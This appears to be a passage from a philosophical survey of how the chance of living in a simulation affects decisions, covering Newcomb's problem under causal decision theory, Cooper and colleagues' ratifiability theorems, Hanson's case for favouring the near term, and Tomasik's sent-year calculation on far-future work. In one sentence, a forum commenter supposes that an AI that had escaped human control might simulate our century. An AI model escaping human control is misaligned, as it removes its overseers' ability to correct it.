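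In the third row, the predictor waits to see what the simulated chooser takes and then sets the contents to match, perhaps so that the chooser won't notice anything odd. Because the simulated chooser's act causes its own payoff here, a purely selfish follower of CDT takes one box.

A selfish agent who doesn't know how the simulation works has reason to one-box if it gives the third arrangement a probability above 1/999 and otherwise expects the simulation to stop at the choice. But this reason isn't very robust. A predictor who has already learned the choice gains little from paying out simulated money, and an eccentric one might reward two-boxing instead. If the agent thinks a simulated million is equally likely to follow either choice, the two possibilities roughly cancel out.

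The simulated chooser may also want more time, which it gets by one-boxing if a cautious predictor simulates one-boxers for a few minutes longer than two-boxers. A selfish agent that thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real should then take one box for this reason alone if it values those minutes at more than $1,000.

### When causal reasoning permits the best policy

Cooper and colleagues ask how far the causal case for one-boxing extends beyond Newcomb's problem. Their agent has a single utility function over final outcomes, so it values the real payoff equally whether it is real or simulated, which in effect sets w to 1. They ask whether CDT, with suitable self-locating beliefs, permits the policy that is best in advance, meaning the one with the highest expected payoff when the choice of policy is treated as evidence about everything that depends on it. A policy may include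 choosing at random. CDT permits any policy that is ratifiable, meaning that it is still best for an agent who expects to follow it.

They build on a result that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. If an agent's policy affects things only through exact copies of the agent, CDT combined with thirding always permits the policy that is best in advance.

Newcomb's problem shows why. Suppose the real and simulated choosers each take one box with probability p. The real chooser's average payoff is $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which rises by $999,000 as p goes from 0 to 1. CDT with thirding adds the effects of one-boxing in the real position (−$1,000) and the simulated one ($1,000,000), then divides by the number of choosers to get $999,000/2, or $499,500. In general, the causal gain from moving towards an act is the slope of the expected payoff in that direction, divided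 by the expected number of choosers. At the best policy, no small change raises the expected payoff, so to a causal reasoner no act looks better than following that policy.

Cooper and colleagues prove three theorems that extend this to agents and predictors who are not exact copies:

- Theorem 2 covers cases where the rest of the world responds as if to a fixed number of sampled choices, for example by running three simulations and following the majority. This works if the response is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients.
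- Theorem 3 needs only a response that varies smoothly, or more exactly one that is differentiable. The agent supposes that the number of simulations depends on its policy, though its act doesn't cause that number.
- Theorem 4 gives the same result for smooth responses without supposing any simulations. The agent's credence in being some part of the world is weighted by how strongly that part responds to its policy.

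In all three cases, CDT permits a policy exactly when no small change towards any act would begin to raise the expected payoff. The best policy is always permitted, but others may be too.

The main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora has to choose twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. In one version, Theodora behaves as if she simulated Dorothea three times before each choice and followed the majority with probability 5/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea has a credence of 6/7 that she is simulated.

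CDT then permits three policies. The best is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which gives Dorothea an expected payoff of about 2.19. Never cooperating gives her about 2.08. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 gives her about 1.68, the worst of any available policy, but if she expects to follow it, she has no causal reason to depart from it. An agent cannot get stuck with a bad policy this way in the standard Newcomb's problem, because the slope is the same everywhere and one-boxing is the only policy that CDT permits.

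These theorems depend on a simulated chooser sharing the real chooser's goals, but not on how long it exists after its choice. Suppose a simulation is certain, the transparent box holds $700,000, and w is 0.5. One-boxing is still the best policy for the real chooser, because it yields $1,000,000 rather than $700,000. But a follower of CDT treats one-boxing as a half chance of a gain it values at $500,000 and a half chance of losing $700,000, so it takes both boxes.

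Even with fully shared goals, CDT can fail if the predictor's response jumps suddenly. Cooper and colleagues prove this as Theorem 5, with an example in which a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance, however small, that the agent will drink it. The agent values good wine at 1, no wine at 0, and poisoned wine at −100, so the best policy is never to drink.

An agent who expects to follow the best policy, which is to leave the wine alone, can be sure that the wine is safe. If it is the real agent, drinking would gain it 1. If it is inside the predictor's forecast, its act makes no difference to the payoff, because it expects the real agent to leave the wine alone whether or not it is poisoned. Drinking therefore looks better on balance, so causal decision theory (CDT) doesn't permit the best policy. Changing the agent's self-locating beliefs can fix this only if the agent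 gives no credence to being the real drinker, denies that its act affects what the drinker does, or believes it may be in a situation that its own policy rules out.

This predictor responds to the probability that the agent drinks, not to a sample of its choices. If that probability is small enough, the agent could leave the bottle untouched in all of three million simulations, and the predictor would still poison the wine.

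## Does the chance of an early stop give the near future more weight?

In Newcomb's problem, the payoff arrives within minutes of the choice. Saving for retirement or working to prevent human extinction brings benefits only decades or centuries later, and achieves nothing in a simulation that stops before then. Someone who may be in a short simulation therefore seems to have a reason to prefer benefits that come soon.

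### Living for today

Hanson concludes that it does, for people with ordinary preferences such as wanting to live long and avoid pain. If few simulations last through all of human history, a simulated world is more likely to end soon than a real one. So he argues that, other things being equal, you should care less about your own future and humanity's if you might be living in a simulation. This advice doesn't depend on knowing how long a typical simulation lasts. It would apply unless every simulation reproduced the whole of history, including the indefinite future.

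His example is a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, run by someone in the future who wants to attend as a guest. The simulation covers one building for one night. If the guest wanders off, the simulators may erase the other partygoers and simulate people in the street instead. A partygoer who knew this would have little reason to save for a pension, but a strong reason to keep the guest from leaving or getting bored.

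A selfish person can simply discount a future benefit by the chance that the simulation stops before it arrives. If you think there is a 5% chance that you are in a simulation that will stop before you retire, your pension is worth 5% less to you. Bostrom thinks Hanson's considerations may be sound but are "quite weak", and that other considerations partly cancel them. He advises people to do much the same things whether or not they are simulated, such as brushing their teeth and being kind.

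### Help that repeats across copies

The adjustment could be much larger for an altruist. Some effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their time and money, think that nearly all the value of their actions lies in the effects over billions of years. By one estimate, 10⁵² people could live in that time. Tomasik, in *How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism*, argues that short simulations weaken this view. He got the idea from a forum thread where Stafforini (2013), in *The simulation argument and human extinction*, suggested that extinction would matter much less if we are simulated, because the simulators would probably soon restart the simulation.

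Tomasik's argument goes like this:

1. Civilisations that spread through space may run many simulations of planets like ours.
2. Most of these stop before the simulated people spread through space themselves, because simulating that stage would take far more computing power.
3. Your copies in these simulations think as you do, so they choose what you choose.
4. If you help people now, your copies do the same, and people benefit in all the simulations as well as in the real history.
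5. If you work for the far future, your copies do that too, but the work pays off only in the real history.

Suppose there is one real history and n simulations of the present century. A near-term project does one unit of good in the real history and one in each simulation. A far-future project does V units of good in the real history, after allowing for the chance that it fails, and none in the simulations. If you and all your copies choose the near-term project, the total is n + 1, and if you all choose the far-future project, the total is V. The near-term project is better when n + 1 is greater than V. If V is a million, there must be at least a million simulations for the near-term project to be better.

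This assumes that every simulation lasts long enough for the help to arrive. Tomasik has in mind simulations that run for at least a few decades. If only one in a thousand of the million simulations lasts that long, the near-term project does about 1,001 units of good instead of a million. If a simulation stops when the donor decides to give, the donation helps nobody in it, in either the near or the far future. The argument therefore depends on simulations that last long enough for near-term help to arrive but stop before the far future.

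### Tomasik's calculation

The far future could be so large that V seems certain to be greater than n + 1, but a larger future would also have room for more simulations. To compare the two effects, Tomasik measures experience in "sent-years". One sent-year is a year of a typical human's experience, and a year of a simpler mind's experience counts for less.

| Symbol | Meaning | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
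| E | Experience on Earth over the next century or two, including animals | E/N is perhaps below 10⁻³⁰ |
| N | Experience in all the computations that an average civilisation runs after this stage | See E |
| T | How much more it matters to influence a unit of far-future experience than a unit of present experience | 10⁴ |
| D | Discount for the difficulty of helping anyone in the far future | 10⁻³ |
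| F | Share of far-future computing, measured by the experience it contains, that goes to full simulations of planets about to colonise space | 10⁻⁶ |

A full simulation is one that includes most or all of the people and animals who seem to exist.

His formula follows from the simple case above. The far future contains N/E times as much experience as the near future, so V is T × D × N/E. The simulations of planets like ours contain F × N of experience, and each contains about E, so n is F × N/E. Let L be the value of far-future work and S the value of short-term work. Then

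L/S = V/(n + 1) = T × D / (E/N + F).

When E/N is much smaller than F, the ratio is about T × D/F, which doesn't depend on the size of the future. Doubling the size of the future doubles the stakes, but it also doubles the number of copies whose work for the far future has no effect.

Tomasik's D combines two discounts. He might be 75% confident that an action will reduce animal suffering soon, but only 53% confident that an action will improve the far future. His chance of being right exceeds his chance of being wrong by 50 points in the first case and 6 in the second, so he applies a discount of about 0.1. He applies a second discount of 0.01 because later generations, or the machines they build, may override what we do. In T, he allows for 0.01% of future minds having experiences 10⁸ times as intense as ours. For F, he supposes that one part in 10,000 of future experience is in simulations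 of ancestors, and that 1% of those simulations cover the period just before space travel.

With these numbers, L/S is 10⁴ × 10⁻³/10⁻⁶, or 10⁷, so far-future work is still about ten million times as valuable as short-term work. If there were no simulations and E/N were 10⁻³⁰, it would be 10³¹ times as valuable. Tomasik thinks it is too early to conclude that the far future dominates, since other inputs could bring the ratio below 1. He expects the far future will probably dominate after further study, but by much less than people who ignore simulations suppose. He favours a mixture of short-term work, far-future work and research into the question.

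The result is very sensitive to the inputs:

| T | D | F | L/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻³ | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |

Short-term work is better only if F is greater than T × D. With Tomasik's T and D, that product is 10, and F can't be more than 1 because it is a share. The simulations limit how much the far future can matter, but on his figures, far-future work would still be ten times as valuable even if future civilisations used all their computing power to simulate planets like ours. To favour short-term work, one has to think that far-future experience matters less than he estimates, or that it is harder to influence.

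### Counting copies for value and for credence

Tomasik derives the formula in two ways. In the first, you are a single person who doesn't know whether you are simulated. You use the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to give yourself a 1/(n + 1) chance of being in the real history, then apply causal decision theory (CDT). Near-term help does one unit of good wherever you are, and far-future work does V/(n + 1) on average. In the second, which draws on Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, you think of yourself as all your copies at once and add up the good they do. Near-term help then does n + 1 units of good and far-future work does V, so the ratio is the same.

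In one derivation, the number of copies lowers your credence that you are real, and in the other it multiplies the good you do. The two derivations agree if you know how many copies there are, but they can give different answers if you don't. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a million simulations exist, and otherwise none do. The table shows how much good a far-future project must do in the real history to be better than one unit of near-term help.

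| Way of reasoning | Far-future good needed |
|---|---|
| One person, SSA | 1.001 |
| One person, SIA | 1,001 |
| All copies, with the original one-in-a-thousand chance | 1,001 |
| All copies, SIA | About 999,000 |

With SSA, you remain 99.9% confident that you are real, so far-future work loses almost no value. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours the hypothesis with more people in your position, so your chance of being real falls to 1/1,001. Adding up the good done by all copies gives the same threshold without changing the original credences. The last row counts the million copies twice, once as evidence that they exist and again when adding up the good they do.

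Aron Vallinder's reply in Stafforini's thread resembles the reasoning in the first row. He says that someone who gives equal credence to Bostrom's three possibilities should cut their estimate of the value of preventing extinction to a third. The far future is so large that this makes little difference.

Tomasik answers that this sort of defence works only if you regard yourself as one of your copies. If you count what all the copies do, even a 1% chance of many simulations matters a lot. With a 1% chance that F is 10⁻⁶ and a 99% chance that it is zero, the advantage of far-future work is about 10⁹, far below 10³¹. This is a good answer for someone who accepts evidential decision theory or Armstrong's linked decisions. A causal decision theorist who uses SSA can reject it, because their own act doesn't cause the copies to help anyone.

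Adding up the good also assumes that the same benefit is worth more when it happens more often. One commenter quoted by Tomasik doubted that duplicates matter much. If a thousand identical histories were worth no more than one, near-term help would be worth a thousandth as much. Far-future work would lose value too if future minds were also duplicates, though they might be more varied. Tomasik replies with an argument from Bostrom that every possible brain state exists somewhere in an infinite universe whatever we do, so if duplicates added no value, nobody could cause additional pain or pleasure. He adds that simulations run by different civilisations would probably differ in detail, even if the people in them made the same choices.

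### Long simulations and limited curiosity

The argument is much weaker if simulations are not disproportionately short. Tomasik considers a case with two simulations that each run a fifth as long as the real universe. Your copies in them also have far futures, so their far-future work can have an effect. If the period before space travel contains only 10⁻²⁰ of the experience in these simulations, and future computers run nothing else, F is also 10⁻²⁰. Given his other estimates, far-future work is then 10²¹ times as valuable as short-term work.

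He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that F is so small, given the reasons to expect many short runs. He also points out that a civilisation can't simulate more experience than its computers can support, so long simulations could at most roughly double the amount of far-future experience at stake. A lack of short simulations is what would weaken his argument, because near-term help would then be multiplied across few copies.

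The size of the future also cancels out only if F stays the same as the future grows. Simulators might want a billion runs of the present century and no more. Then n stays at a billion, and a larger future makes far-future work more valuable without adding near-term copies. With E/N at 10⁻³⁰, L/S would be about 10²². Tomasik allows that simulators with enormous computing power might lose interest in running more. But he expects a few to value simulating their ancestors for its own sake, and guesses that this would keep F above something like 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²⁰. Even if F is 10⁻¹⁵, L/S is 10¹⁶.

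### If hardly anyone else is simulated

Near-term help also does good only if there are people to receive it. Hanson suggests that some people in a simulated crowd might be simple programs that wiggle and mumble, and that you needn't care about them as much. With the computing power needed to simulate everyone on Earth in detail, simulators could instead run about seven billion simulations that each contain only one detailed mind.

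The forum post *Is Our Universe A Newcomb's Paradox Simulation?* suggests that people who think they are simulated might pursue their own pleasure, while those who think they are real should work for the long-term future. A commenter replied that this makes sense if you are the only mind in the simulation, but that you should probably still act altruistically if you are unsure who else is there.

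The post also treats the choice as evidence. If people like us work for the future rather than choose pleasure, our descendants are more likely to survive and run simulations, so we are more likely to be in one. The commenter objected that aliens, or an AI that had escaped human control, might simulate our century even if we left no descendants.

One-person simulations don't directly change Tomasik's ratio, because F includes only full simulations. But if simulators ran them instead of full simulations, F would be lower and the ratio would change. In a one-person simulation, neither near-term help nor far-future work benefits anyone else, which strengthens the case for selfishness over both.

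Tomasik doubts that most of your copies are alone. Simulators who run huge numbers of simulations of you are probably rarer than those who simulate all sorts of people. It may also be hard to fake your friends convincingly without simulating them, and their behaviour depends on friends of their own. He finds it more plausible that small simulations without detailed animals outnumber simulations with them by five or twenty to one. Only one in six or one in 21 of your copies would then live in a world with detailed animals to help.

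### Effects on the simulators

A choice in a short simulation can still have lasting effects if the simulators act on what they see. Vallinder suggested in Stafforini's thread that simulators might run many histories to find out how civilisations avoid destroying themselves. Work on preventing extinction inside a simulation could then help the world outside, even if the simulation stopped soon afterwards. He also noted that simulators able to model the physical world accurately might not need this help, and that they might shut the simulations down once they had their answer.

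Tomasik considers this a weak reason to favour far-future work. Simulators who wanted general knowledge would probably do better to use advanced AI than to simulate a planet of primates. If they only wanted to see how civilisations develop, it isn't clear what we should do differently, and we might not share their values. He adds that they would learn little from one simulation among many, just as a single response matters little in a survey of 5,000 people. But this last reply is hard to combine with counting all your copies, because 5,000 copies giving the same response would together determine the survey's result.

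Near-term help might also affect how the simulators use their computers. One of Tomasik's examples is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there. If simulating wildlife takes a lot of computing power, having fewer animals frees some for other simulations, which may also contain suffering animals. If a 10% cut in wildlife allowed simulators to run 10% more planets, it would prevent hardly any suffering. Tomasik expects the effect to be smaller, because the simulators may also have to model weather, soil and water. If 99% of the computing goes to lifeless processes, halving life saves only 0.5% of it. Some other help, such as more humane slaughter of farm animals, would barely change the computing load.
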